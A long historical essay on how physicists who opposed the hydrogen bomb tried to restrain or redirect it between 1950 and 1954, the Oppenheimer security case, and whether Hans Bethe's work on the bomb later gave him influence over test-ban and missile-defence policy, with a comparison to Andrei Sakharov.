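Between 1950 and 1954, physicists who had argued against the hydrogen bomb repeatedly tried to use their access to the government to limit or redirect the project. Sometimes they tried to stop, delay or limit it. More often they tried to change how it was carried out, for example by moving Los Alamos's theorists to other weapons. They got some of the changes they wanted, chiefly better atomic bombs, but their requests for restraint did not delay the first full test.

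### Protecting the work on fission bombs

The General Advisory Committee had condemned the Super, but its membership had changed by the time it met in September 1950. Fermi, Seaborg and Rowe had left when their terms ended, and one of the newcomers, the chemist Willard Libby, was a colleague of Teller's at the University of Chicago. The members were still sceptical. Ulam and Fermi had found that burning in the classical Super would probably die out, while fission bomb designers were progressing so fast that they might double the stockpile. According to Galison and Bernstein, the committee advised that preparations for the 1951 fusion tests should not jeopardise fission work. It admitted to "misgivings" about the intensive thermonuclear effort and noted "with regret" that it was already interfering with the fission programme.

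Los Alamos did not move its theorists back to fission. It soon halted nearly all work on the classical Super, but did so to concentrate on the fusion experiment planned for May 1951, the kind of test the committee had wanted to keep from dominating the laboratory's work.

The Korean War strengthened the case for fission bombs that winter. When Senator McMahon telephoned Gordon Dean on 6 December to ask where he would be if the Soviets attacked that night, Dean pointed to the stock of atomic bombs. Around the same time, a ten-man panel under Oppenheimer reported on the country's long-range objectives in atomic weapons. The panel thought Korea had shown the value of fission weapons in small wars as well as all-out ones, and that Los Alamos should make them smaller and more efficient. It called the hydrogen bomb a long-range project, and wrote that only "a timely recognition" of this would free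 the laboratory's resources for basic fission studies.

Strauss, who had left the AEC the previous spring, told Dean in February 1951 that Oppenheimer was "sabotaging" the programme. The charge was unfair to the panel, which included Alvarez and three generals who usually supported the bomb, and whose technical forecast was reasonable at the time. Dean did not defend Oppenheimer, but replied that the people at Los Alamos believed in the Super and mentioned several ways to speed up the work: a new division at the laboratory, an enthusiast in charge of the programme, a second laboratory, and a design group at Princeton. All of these happened within eighteen months, although Dean opposed a second laboratory. Less than a month after the conversation, Teller and Ulam issued the report on their new design, after which nobody could treat the bomb as a distant prospect.

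### Atomic bombs as a substitute

Some opponents tried to make the hydrogen bomb look unnecessary. In early 1952 a study group called Vista, headed by DuBridge, produced a top-secret report that urged the armed forces to prepare to fight with atomic weapons on the battlefield and to depend less on strategic bombing. Oppenheimer wrote part of it, and the group included two other physicists who had opposed the bomb, Robert Bacher and Charles Lauritsen. The report implied that the hydrogen bomb was unimportant. Leaders of the Air Force, whose main business was strategic bombing, took it as an attack on their service. They did not change their plans, but they began to look into Oppenheimer's left-wing past.

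Bethe made a more technical version of the argument in his memorandum of 28 May 1952 on the history of the programme. He noted that the fission bomb of 1946 had yielded 20 kilotons, that Los Alamos was now designing one of 500 kilotons, and that a megaton seemed feasible with more fissionable material. The first fusion device would weigh about 80 tons, too much for a practical weapon. Bethe expected a deliverable one to take at least a year and a half to two years more, and to remain heavier and far more complicated than a fission bomb. He concluded that the two kinds of weapon had come "rather close to each other" in power, and that this would reduce the practical usefulness of the fusion bomb.

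The Americans tested both kinds in November 1952. The first, a fusion device code-named Mike, exploded on 1 November at Eniwetok, an atoll in the Pacific. Dean reported that the island it stood on was gone, replaced by an underwater crater about 1,500 yards across. He described the next shot, King, as the proof test of a half-megaton fission bomb to be dropped from a bomber. King succeeded two weeks after Mike, with about forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

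Some of King's designers, including Theodore Taylor, had thought of it as a possible fallback superweapon. But Galison and Bernstein find that King's success "in no way dampened enthusiasm" for the hydrogen bomb. Much of the reason was that Mike had released about ten megatons, some twenty times as much as King. In March 1954, only sixteen months after Mike, the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb that an aircraft could carry. Bethe had been a little too pessimistic about the time and badly wrong about the yields.

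Even if the yields had been closer, King would have done little to restrain the hydrogen bomb project. It strengthened DuBridge's 1949 argument that atomic bombs could destroy any realistic target. But officials who wanted the hydrogen bomb so that the Soviets would not be alone in having it did not want a substitute, however powerful.

### The second laboratory

Teller left Los Alamos in the autumn of 1951 and campaigned for a rival laboratory. The GAC thought Los Alamos was adequate for both kinds of weapon, and Oppenheimer opposed the plan. Bethe recalled that the few senior people at Los Alamos who knew of the campaign lost time answering it at a critical stage in the preparations for Mike. Bethe wrote his memorandum of May 1952 as part of that answer and sent it to Dean, with copies for Oppenheimer, Bradbury and David Griggs, a geophysicist who worked for the Air Force.

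He wanted to correct the impressions that the Soviets could have reached a usable weapon by straightforward development from what Fuchs had told them, and that the American programme had gone more slowly since January 1950 than it could have. On the second point, he noted that about 75 per cent of the Theoretical Division's work was now on fusion, as was all the work of Wheeler's group at Princeton. He added that engineers had started on the test device in October 1951, before the theory had settled, as they had during the war. He wrote that the work had gone forward "at maximum speed" since the new design was invented.

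This was an odd position for Bethe, who had told Dean two years earlier that he could not in good conscience do this work. Teller's campaign had shifted the argument to whether Los Alamos was working fast enough, and Bethe could defend his colleagues only by saying that it was. He did not reject a second laboratory outright, and wrote that the collaboration of "another competent laboratory" would be desirable in testing components of later weapons.

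The AEC established the new laboratory at Livermore, California, in July. Bethe argued in 1954 that it had not sped up the hydrogen bomb and could not have, because Los Alamos had already planned the essentials of the 1954 tests. Bradbury pointed out that year that Los Alamos had developed every successful thermonuclear weapon so far. If they were right, the opponents' failure made little difference to the first bombs. It mattered more later, because the country now had two laboratories designing nuclear weapons, and Bethe acknowledged in 1982 that Livermore had since contributed greatly to those weapons.

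### Attempts to put off the first test

Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had directed American military research during the war, made the most ambitious attempt. In early 1952 he became convinced that the first true thermonuclear explosion would end the last chance of keeping such weapons out of the world, and he took the case privately to Acheson. That spring Acheson set up a panel on disarmament and asked it about the long-term possibilities of arms control with the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer chaired it, and its members included Bush and Allen Dulles, deputy director of the CIA. To Acheson's surprise, the panel tried to prevent the autumn test and to bar all thermonuclear tests by either side.

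The panel reasoned that nobody could develop a hydrogen bomb without testing one, so an agreement not to test would keep both countries from getting it. Each side could detect a large explosion from outside the other's territory, so the agreement would need no inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had suggested much the same in 1949. The panel added a deadline, because the proposal made sense only before anyone had tested successfully. The panel's memorandum is undated, but the State Department's *Policy of the United States With Respect to Atomic Energy* places it just before a paper of 5 September, so the members probably finished it about eight weeks before the test.

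The proposal to delay the test found no support in Washington. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's executive secretary and later President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1982 that Secretary of State Acheson saw the plan's momentum as irresistible, "almost surely correctly", and would not try to change it. Bundy also thought that nobody ever asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of an agreement. Bush had respected the rules of secrecy and gone as high as he could, so he took the argument no higher than Acheson, who had decided against it nearly three years before.

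Nobody knows whether Moscow would have agreed. The panel's best advantage was that it could offer Stalin a bargain before he knew whether the bomb would work, but there is no sign that he had any doubts about building one. The panel also could not have known that he would die within six months of its memorandum, or that a short postponement would have left the choice to a new American president dealing with new Soviet leaders.

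Bethe asked for far less. On 9 September he wrote to Dean suggesting that the test be moved from 1 November, three days before the presidential election, to 15 November, or 5 November at the earliest. He feared that politicians or columnists would use the test in the campaign and make atomic weapons a partisan issue, or lead the public to think the country invincible and free to take risks abroad. He was most concerned about the reaction in Western Europe. He thought news of the bomb would frighten people there, and a few belligerent or careless remarks by Americans would help Communist propaganda persuade them that the United States was preparing for war. Wellerstein, who published the letter, remarks that Bethe did not mention the arms race. Bethe also assured Dean that a delay of two weeks or a month would have an "almost unnoticeable" effect on the laboratory's programme.

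The AEC did not take the advice. The news leaked within hours of the explosion, but no newspaper printed it until 7 November, so the test stayed out of the campaign anyway. In the official announcement on 16 November, the government justified further work by the lack of "effective and enforceable arrangements" for controlling armaments (State Department, 1952). The panel had wanted to use the test to seek such arrangements.

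Truman shared some of Bethe's worry. Galison and Bernstein write that he tried to postpone the test until after election day, but that the AEC's advisers judged even a brief delay too wasteful. In Bundy's account, Truman instead took the suggestion to wait as a proposal to let politics affect national security. Both accounts can be right if Truman hoped for a delay but thought politics was no reason to order one, and so left the decision to people who had technical reasons to refuse. Either way, Truman, who had ordered the bomb, did not get a delay of a few days in the autumn of 1952, so Bethe, an adviser on leave from Cornell, had little hope of getting one.

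### The moratorium of 1954

The 15-megaton Bravo test of March 1954 was nearly twice as powerful as its designers predicted. Its fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, made the crew ill and killed one of them. Protests followed in many countries. Arthur Compton, who had supported the bomb since the late 1940s, wrote to the White House on 31 March asking for a halt to testing.

President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, seriously considered seeking a moratorium with the Soviets. At a National Security Council meeting on 6 May, Eisenhower worried that the world would go on thinking of Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and Dulles said that the country was losing ground with its allies every day. The GAC had warned in 1949 that the bomb would turn world opinion against the United States. But Strauss, Eisenhower's choice as AEC chairman, joined the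 Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs in opposing any halt, and on 23 June Eisenhower reluctantly gave way.

| Date | Who | What they wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1950 | Bethe, visiting Los Alamos | Support for the GAC's 1949 report | Almost universal hostility |
| September to November 1950 | GAC | Fusion tests not to harm fission work | Los Alamos concentrated on the fusion test |
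| Winter 1950–51 | Oppenheimer's long-range panel | Hydrogen bomb treated as a distant prospect | The new design overtook the advice |
| 1951–52 | GAC, Oppenheimer, Bethe's memorandum | Keep the work at Los Alamos and answer the charge of delay | AEC founded Livermore in July 1952 |
| September 1951 | Los Alamos, against Teller | Full test in November 1952, not months earlier | The laboratory kept its date |
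| Early 1952 | Vista group | More battlefield atomic weapons, less strategic bombing | Air Force turned against Oppenheimer |
| Early 1952 | Bush, privately | No first test | Acheson declined |
| Spring to autumn 1952 | State Department panel | No first test, and a ban on such tests | No support in Washington |
| 9 September 1952 | Bethe | Test on 15 November, or at least after the election | AEC kept to 1 November |
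| Autumn 1952 | Truman | A brief delay past the election | AEC's advisers called it wasteful |
| November 1952 | Some of King's designers | A fission bomb as a fallback | King worked, and the fusion programme went on |
| March to June 1954 | Compton, then Eisenhower and Dulles | A halt to testing | Strauss, the Defense Secretary and the Joint Chiefs prevailed |

### Interventions that helped the weapon

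The cautious side won only one dispute over a date, the one between Los Alamos and Teller. Teller's schedule would have put the full test between May and July 1952 instead of November. That would have been too early to include a redesign without which, by Bethe's account, the test would probably have failed. The difficulties that led to the redesign appeared in March 1952, in the problem the designers had considered the easiest of the four main theoretical ones. The theorists finished the new version by June.

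Bethe's account is the main evidence for this, and the government has blacked out most of the technical detail. He wrote it before anyone knew whether Mike would work. His judgement is probably sound. Teller could have answered that an earlier deadline would have made the laboratory find the difficulty sooner, but the difficulty arose in work that nobody was worried about, and people in a hurry tend to leave such work until last.

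Bradbury and Marshall Holloway, who directed the project, held out for November, but they wanted the bomb built and were not trying to slow it. Bethe, who arrived in February, defended their date against the charge that it was too slow. If Teller had prevailed, the test might have failed that summer, just as Oppenheimer and Bush were preparing to argue that the government should not hold one. A public failure might have strengthened their case, although Teller would surely have blamed it on them. Bethe had once hoped that the bomb would prove impossible, but in the spring of 1952 he was helping to protect it from Teller's impatience.

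The opponents' most successful influence on the weapons program also helped the hydrogen bomb. From 1947 the GAC had pressed for better fission weapons, including small-diameter bombs, which at first held little interest for the armed forces. Los Alamos built them, and by 1954, Bethe wrote, the military were "clamoring" for more. In the same essay he listed four requirements for a hydrogen bomb: an idea, a large enough team of competent people, efficient fission bombs and fast computers. He thought the fission bomb was perhaps the most important, because designers had to adapt it closely to setting off the fusion fuel, and Los Alamos did not understand fission explosions well enough to do that until 1950 or 1951.

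Bradbury agreed, saying in a September 1954 press statement (reprinted in Los Alamos Science, 1983) that success with fusion weapons "had to follow" great success with fission weapons. Both men were defending the laboratory's priorities, but their point holds whatever their motives, because every hydrogen bomb design began with a fission explosion. Oppenheimer and DuBridge wanted better atomic bombs so that the country could do without the Super, but Los Alamos used what it learned from the improved bombs to build the Super.

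### What the advisers paid

In the spring of 1952 supporters of the bomb tried to remove Oppenheimer from the GAC, where his six-year term was about to end. Four chemists wrote to Truman. Harold Urey, the discoverer of deuterium, told him that Oppenheimer and his followers had obstructed the bomb even after the President had ordered it. Kenneth Pitzer of Berkeley, a former AEC research director, complained that Oppenheimer had "dragged the brakes ever since". Wendell Latimer warned against a man with a "mystic pacifist philosophy", and Farrington Daniels of Wisconsin proposed Pitzer and Latimer as replacements. Strauss reportedly went to see Truman. McMahon's aide William Borden wrote that only a complete insider could know whether a candidate was "on Oppie's team or on the team that wants to build H-bombs".

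Conant heard of the campaign in May and noted in his diary that some of "the boys" had their axe out for him, Oppenheimer and DuBridge. Truman did not reappoint the three, and they attended their last meeting on 14 June. The campaign may not have been decisive, since Fermi, Seaborg and Rowe had also left when their terms expired, and Seaborg had supported the bomb. The new chairman, Rabi, had signed the harsher of the two annexes in 1949. But the three who left in 1952 had all signed the majority annex, and the committee lost its most determined opponents of the bomb when they left.

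Pitzer had also gone to the FBI in April and suggested that Oppenheimer might be disloyal. Teller did not go that far when the FBI interviewed him in May. He told the agents that Oppenheimer might resent any improvement on his own achievement, and said he hoped the government would relieve Oppenheimer of all military work. He also claimed that Oppenheimer had sent Bethe to Los Alamos to find out whether the bomb was feasible. At Teller's request, the FBI left this out of the report it circulated, because he thought his position would become untenable if other scientists learned what he had said. Bethe had said openly that he hoped the bomb was impossible, and Teller had recast this as a mission on Oppenheimer's behalf.

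The Soviet test of August 1953 persuaded Strauss that Oppenheimer and Conant had been dangerously wrong, and he soon sent for Oppenheimer's security file. In November Borden accused Oppenheimer of being a Soviet spy, citing his opposition to the hydrogen bomb as part of the evidence. The AEC made that opposition one of its charges. A three-man board under Gordon Gray, a former Secretary of the Army, heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The board asked why he had opposed the bomb, whether his motives made him disloyal or a security risk, and whether he had gone on opposing it after Truman's order.

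The witnesses at Oppenheimer's hearing divided largely by whether they had supported the hydrogen bomb in 1949. All eight who testified against him had supported it. Most of those who spoke for him had opposed it, including Bethe, Fermi, Rabi, Conant and Lilienthal, but five early supporters also defended him, among them Bradbury, Dean and von Neumann. Teller testified that he would like to see the country's vital interests in hands that he understood better and therefore trusted more.

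Gray dismissed the charge about the hydrogen bomb as irrelevant, but then brought it back in another form, writing that anyone advising the government on such matters should be genuinely convinced that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy pointed out that Eisenhower himself would have failed this test. On 6 May, the last day of the board's hearings, Eisenhower complained to the National Security Council that the country looked like a warmonger.

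At the end of June the AEC took away Oppenheimer's clearance. The majority relied on his character and associations, not his advice about the bomb, but his critics had made that advice central to the case. Henry Smyth, the only commissioner left of the three who had recommended against the bomb in 1949, voted for him. Bethe, who had refused the work far more publicly than Oppenheimer had, kept his clearance. He lacked Oppenheimer's left-wing past and powerful enemies, and he had spent much of 1952 working on the device.

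### Did the opponents delay the bomb?

Oppenheimer's accusers believed that the opponents inside the project had slowed it. Teller testified that if Oppenheimer had given the Super his moral support in 1945, many scientists would have stayed at Los Alamos and the country would have had the bomb "just about 4 years earlier". Strauss wrote to the congressional committee in December 1952 that the project had lagged because some physicists disliked it and its staff was small. He thought that Truman's decision had come "in the very nick of time". If they were right, the opponents slowed the project more than any of their memoranda suggest.

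Bethe told the board under oath that there had been no delay, because before early 1951 the laboratory had no sound idea for more people to work on. In his essay, he also rejected the notion of "three lost years" between 1946 and 1949. He argued that more theorists in those years would have worked on the classical Super and, at best, learned by the autumn of 1949 that it was hopeless. He added that even if someone had thought of the new design early, Los Alamos would have lacked the staff, fission bombs and computers to carry it out quickly. The computers of 1952 did in days what had taken weeks on ENIAC and would have taken months with the laboratory's 1947 equipment.

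Bradbury defended the laboratory just as firmly. He recalled that the staff had voluntarily moved to a six-day week in March 1950 and kept it up for almost three years. He guessed that an all-out effort on fusion in 1946 would have left the country with a fraction of its atomic stockpile and discouraged the staff so much that the laboratory might not have survived. He thought the laboratory's approach had probably produced the hydrogen bomb years earlier than any other would have.

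All of these witnesses had a stake in the answer. Bethe and Bradbury were answering a charge close to disloyalty, and Teller and Strauss were explaining why the country had not followed their advice sooner. Bethe was also willing to bargain over the history. In November 1954, when Teller was writing his own account, Bethe urged him to make clear that technical ignorance had caused the only essential delays after Truman's decision. Bethe warned that he would otherwise publish an article that "must be hard on you."

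Teller's figure of four years is hard to accept. It assumes that someone would have found the new design by about 1947, and that Los Alamos could then have built it in a year or two without the computers and fission bombs it used for Mike. It also concerns Oppenheimer's lack of enthusiasm in 1945, four years before the GAC condemned the Super. Nothing suggests that the opponents delayed the project after the spring of 1951. Los Alamos tested Mike in the month it had proposed fourteen months earlier.

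The accusers have a better case for 1950, and Bradbury's cables support it. He complained to the AEC that year that the attitude of Oppenheimer, Bethe and Weisskopf made recruiting harder, though four years later he denied any delay. In April 1950 Teller told Borden that the GAC's attitude was "a serious difficulty in our recruiting efforts". Some capable theorists did stay away. But Bethe was still refusing to join at the time, and Weisskopf had no seat on the GAC, so this loss came as much from physicists who stayed out of the project as from those inside it.

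The absence of the physicists who refused to join in 1950 may still have made little difference to when the bomb was finished. Los Alamos would have assigned them to the classical Super, a design that was going to fail. But they might have shown this sooner than Ulam did with one assistant, and Teller might then have started looking for another design a few months earlier. In that case, the refusals did delay the bomb, because Los Alamos took longer to discover that the design would fail.

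## Did working on the bomb give Bethe more influence over arms control later?

By 1954 the opponents inside the hydrogen bomb project had achieved little through their access. Bethe's later career is better evidence that joining was worthwhile. Over the next thirty years he advised Eisenhower, chaired the panel that first designed a system for policing a test ban, and campaigned against two missile defence programmes. That record supports the argument that joining brought influence only if he changed what governments did and the hydrogen bomb work was a large part of the reason he could.

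### The test ban

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and made Bethe one of its first members. People in many countries had been protesting fallout since the Bravo test of 1954, but the Joint Chiefs, the Defense Department and the AEC opposed a halt to testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, they argued that nobody could be sure of catching the Soviets if they cheated, and that a halt would hold back work on smaller and "clean" weapons. Bethe suggested that the government find out whether the Soviets could hide a test.

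In January 1958 the National Security Council ordered a study, and Bethe chaired a working group drawn from PSAC, the Defense Department, the AEC and the CIA. The group reported in March that the existing American network was already excellent at detecting Soviet explosions of 10 kilotons or more in the air or on the surface. Underground tests were harder to identify because they look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The Soviet Union and China had about 2,500 seismic disturbances a year above a certain size. About 45 well-placed stations could identify 88 per cent as earthquakes, leaving about 300 that might be bombs. The group therefore wanted about 70 stations on Soviet and Chinese soil, some rights to fly over both countries, and inspectors free to go at once to any suspicious site.

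The group did not recommend a halt to testing. Its members thought it undesirable to stop before that year's American test series ended, and they could not agree whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily. The State Department's summary describes the group as supporting a suspension, which overstates what its members wrote. With the AEC and the Pentagon taking part, the group did tell Eisenhower that monitors could enforce a ban on everything except some small underground tests.

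Around the same time, Moscow announced that it was stopping its own tests. Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the real danger was the weapons rather than the tests, but that public opinion demanded a halt. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in July and August to discuss monitoring. Opponents of a ban objected to Bethe's joining the American delegation, so he went only as an adviser, though Garwin and Gottfried describe him as an influential one. His work on the bomb in 1952 had evidently not won over the people who most wanted more bombs. The experts agreed on a network of 180 stations, which they concluded could detect underground explosions of more than five kilotons.

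Their agreement soon came under attack. American underground tests that autumn showed that the experts could be as confident of detecting tests as they had claimed only at 20 kilotons and above, not at five. Teller and his colleagues then worked out that a bomb set off in the middle of a huge cavity would shake the ground much less than one packed tightly in rock, because the pressure on the walls would be too low to crush them. They thought this could weaken the seismic signal by as much as a factor of 70. A 300-kiloton test would then look like one of about four kilotons, below the limit agreed at Geneva. Bethe was sceptical, but his own analysis showed that the idea was right in principle, even though it damaged his cause. He had also put the physics first in 1952, when he refuted one of Teller's objections to a bomb that Bethe himself hoped would fail.

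*Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, an early-1960s article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, called Bethe and Teller the "now-classic example" of scientific opinion resting on political judgement. That is fair, since by then the two largely agreed about the cavities but disagreed about how much risk of Soviet cheating the country should accept. In the *Atlantic Monthly* in 1960, Bethe wrote that insisting on complete security could make the country less secure.

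Washington demanded more inspections a year to check for underground tests than Moscow would allow. In the treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Bethe's group had made the same distinction between tests that outsiders could easily detect and tests that they could not. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, had also proposed banning only atmospheric tests in January 1959, so the idea did not depend on Bethe.

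Garwin and von Hippel credit Bethe with getting the White House to take up the issue, and they treat his panel's design as the basis for the Geneva talks. Both men worked with Bethe and admired him, but the dates and documents support their account. The historian Sarah Bridger makes a more modest claim in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (2011). She names Bethe and Rabi among the advisers who pushed Eisenhower towards a ban, and gives the key role in ratifying the 1963 treaty to Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Bethe probably brought the talks forward and made them more practical. He did not get the ban he wanted, and the United States held most of its nuclear tests after 1963, underground.

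### Campaigning from outside

The chemist Linus Pauling had turned down Oppenheimer's wartime invitation to run the chemistry division at Los Alamos, and he did not work on the hydrogen bomb. In 1957 he started a scientists' appeal to end all nuclear testing. According to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, and the list grew to 11,000 worldwide within a few months. Pauling presented the appeal to the United Nations in January 1958, the same month the government ordered Bethe's study.

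Linus Pauling suffered more for his campaign against nuclear testing than Bethe did for his arms control work. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped Pauling collect signatures, and he refused to give them. In October 1963, on the day the Partial Test Ban Treaty came into force, the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that he had won the Peace Prize.

Pauling and others like him helped create the public opinion that Eisenhower and Dulles felt they had to satisfy. Bethe's group could rebut the AEC's claim that the Soviets would cheat, which the protesters could not do with petitions. But without the protests, Eisenhower would have had much less reason to ask how to police a ban. The treaty removed most of the fallout that had alarmed the public but let the laboratories go on developing weapons, which Bethe had hoped to restrict. On this evidence, the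 outsiders' pressure mattered at least as much as the insiders' advice.

Outsiders also did technical work. In 1986 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American group, arranged with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov to set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Bethe's group had called such stations essential 28 years earlier, but the two governments had never agreed on them. Three physicists describe the disarmament work of those years in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (Physics Today, 2026).

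### Missile defence

Bethe had more success opposing missile defence. He served for years on PSAC's Strategic Military Panel, which recognised early that an attacker could cheaply defeat a defence of cities by using decoys and other disguises. The panel also expected any defence to provoke an arms build-up. When the Soviets put interceptors around Moscow, the Americans aimed more missiles at the city.

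In 1967 President Johnson gave way to political pressure and ordered a system called Sentinel, officially a "light" defence against China. Bethe had already decided to oppose such a decision in public. He and Richard Garwin published their case in *Scientific American* in March 1968, after a security review. They explained how any country able to build intercontinental missiles could also neutralise the defence. Bethe testified to Congress, advised senators privately, and in March 1969 spoke at the first public event of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "I know you are against ABM," he told the crowd, "and I'm here to tell you why!" (ABM stood for anti-ballistic missile.)

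His joke was accurate about the order of events. The Pentagon had planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of Chicago, Boston, Seattle and other cities, and residents feared an accident. Garwin and von Hippel write that the protests gave opponents an audience in Congress, and that hundreds of physicists used the article to inform members. In 1972 President Nixon signed a treaty that limited each country to two interceptor sites, later reduced to one. The Americans closed theirs in 1976 after a few months of operation. In Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel wrote that public opposition, which he located mainly in the suburbs, had forced Nixon to negotiate. The article probably mattered because it reached people who already had a reason to read it.

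Bethe's clearance mattered more in this case than in most. In *Advice and Dissent*, Primack and von Hippel (1974) describe officials publicly misrepresenting the confidential advice they had received on how well Sentinel and its successor, Safeguard, would work. Only someone who knew that advice could tell the public it was being misled. But critics could argue against the system without clearance. Ralph Lapp, a Manhattan Project physicist who had given up all government work, also attacked Sentinel. Time's *Nuclear Weapons ABM Dangers* describes him as free to speak because he had cut those ties.

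The victory also had a downside, which Bethe described to Martin Sherwin in a 1982 interview published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In about 1967 his panel considered MIRV, which put several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. Until then an attacker needed at least one missile to destroy one missile in its silo, so striking first gained nothing. With MIRV, one missile could threaten several. The panel's members all saw the danger and wrote a paper against MIRV, but did not make it very strong because they were concentrating on missile defence. MIRV went ahead, and Bethe counted the failure to stop it among the worst missed opportunities of the arms race. Another was Kennedy's failure to stop at 200 Minuteman missiles in 1961, once it was clear that the Soviets were behind. Bethe blamed Wiesner and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, two insiders he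 admired, for not urging Kennedy to stop there.

### Star Wars and the appeal of 1995

In March 1983 the White House invited Bethe and Victor Weisskopf to dinner without explaining why. That evening President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, a plan to defend the country against Soviet missiles. Teller lobbied both guests to support it. Bethe had just come from a briefing at Livermore on an X-ray laser meant to destroy missiles as they climbed. He turned down a television interview that night and persuaded the Union of Concerned Scientists not to hold a press conference, because he wanted to check first whether the laser would work.

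Bethe soon concluded that the Soviets could defeat the X-ray laser. Launched from the ground, it would have to climb high enough to have a line of sight over the curve of the earth to a rocket thousands of kilometres away while the rocket's engine was still burning. The Soviets could build rockets that burned out sooner, inside the atmosphere, where X-rays travel only a short distance. Bethe, Garwin and others also studied lasers and other weapons based on satellites. Their first report contained a serious error, greatly exaggerating how many satellites the system would need. Kurt Gottfried, a co-author, found the mistake, and they corrected it at once. Their conclusion still held because the Soviets could add missiles more cheaply than the Americans could add defences.

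Garwin and von Hippel think this criticism contributed significantly to Congress's loss of support for the programme, and that the programme lost most of its funding. The first claim is plausible, since members of Congress held up the report while questioning officials. The critics' effect on the budget is harder to judge, because the end of the Cold War removed the main reason for the system.

Bethe's 1995 call for scientists to stop working on nuclear weapons had the least visible result. He delivered it at Los Alamos, but in their two tributes to him, his collaborators name no one who left weapons work because of it. The United States had already stopped testing in 1992, and governments had begun negotiating a comprehensive test ban in 1994.

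### What the hydrogen bomb added to his standing

Bethe's influence over arms control came mostly from his work in physics, his wartime post at Los Alamos and his clearance as a consultant, all of which he had before 1950. He had also helped found the Federation of American Scientists in 1945.

Other people held the same offices without working on the hydrogen bomb. Lee DuBridge, who had signed the General Advisory Committee's majority annex, chaired PSAC's predecessor in the mid-1950s and became Nixon's science adviser in 1969. Wiesner, an electrical engineer, had spent most of the war on radar. Weisskopf had refused to work on the bomb, and the White House wanted his support in 1983 as much as Bethe's.

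The best evidence that working on the bomb did give Bethe more influence is technical. A note in the AEC's records, *Meeting #1331, 5 February 58* (1958), mentions a pre-1958 "Bethe panel" on foreign nuclear tests. Its members had to understand how hydrogen bombs worked to judge from air samples and other traces what the Soviets had exploded. The 1958 working group also had to estimate what each country could build without further tests, including light two-stage hydrogen warheads for submarine missiles. A physicist who had stayed out of the hydrogen bomb effort since 1949 would have known much less about these subjects, and the Pentagon could have dismissed his opinion.

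Working on the bomb may also have protected Bethe's security clearance. After Oppenheimer lost his in 1954, Bethe took over his role as the country's "scientist of conscience", in the words of American Scientist. If Bethe had kept refusing to work on the bomb and campaigning against it through 1952, Strauss might have tried to have his clearance revoked too. Rabi's career makes this less likely, since he signed the harsher annex and later chaired the GAC, but Rabi had also helped with the bomb.

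| What Bethe did | What it required | What the hydrogen bomb work added |
|---|---|---|
| Joined PSAC, 1957 | Reputation, wartime record, clearance | Little, judging by Wiesner and DuBridge |
| Chaired the 1958 study | Knowledge of detection and of both sides' warheads | A good deal |
| Advised at Geneva, 1958 | The same, and the trust of both sides | Some, though ban opponents still objected to him |
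| Opposed Sentinel from 1968 | Clearance and years on the missile panel | Little directly |
| Opposed Star Wars from 1983 | Physics, and a briefing at Livermore | Little directly |
| Appealed to scientists, 1995 | Seniority from the Manhattan Project | Very little |

Clearance helped Bethe in nearly every case, and its effect is easy to confuse with that of his hydrogen bomb work. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Memories of Dick Garwin* explains that a cleared co-author like Garwin protected outsiders from the usual reply that their calculations were irrelevant because they had not seen the secrets. Bethe gave them the same protection, but he could have kept his clearance by consulting on fission weapons, which he had been willing to do all along.

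### Sakharov

The case that building bombs earned a physicist a hearing is stronger for Andrei Sakharov than for Bethe. Sakharov joined the Soviet project in 1948. He wrote in his memoirs that nobody asked whether he wanted to, but that he worked with conviction because he thought the world would be safer if the Soviet Union could match the Americans. He supplied a central idea for the device of August 1953 and helped design the more powerful bomb of 1955. By the late 1950s he was troubled by fallout, which he calculated would eventually kill thousands of people for each megaton exploded.

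The Americans, British and Soviets all stopped testing in late 1958. In July 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told his weapons scientists that the tests would start again. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would mostly help the Americans. Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others, telling him to leave foreign policy to those who understood it. Sakharov went back to work, and that October the Soviets exploded a bomb he had helped design. Its yield, about 50 megatons, was the largest ever.

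In September 1962 Sakharov tried to stop the test of a bomb that nearly duplicated one from another laboratory. He appealed to Efim Slavsky, the minister in charge, and then telephoned Khrushchev. The test went ahead, and he later described this as one of the hardest lessons of his life. Very few scientists in any country could have reached the head of government by telephone, but the call achieved no more than Bethe had by writing to Gordon Dean ten years earlier.

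Sakharov had more success in 1962, when he suggested to Slavsky a ban on all tests except underground ones. A colleague had reminded him of this Western idea, which would avoid the dispute over inspection. Slavsky later told him that it had interested the top leadership, and Khrushchev accepted such a treaty the next year. Sakharov was proud of his part, but it is uncertain how much his suggestion mattered. The Americans and the British had formally offered the same terms in August 1962, and the Cuban missile crisis that October gave Khrushchev other reasons to agree.

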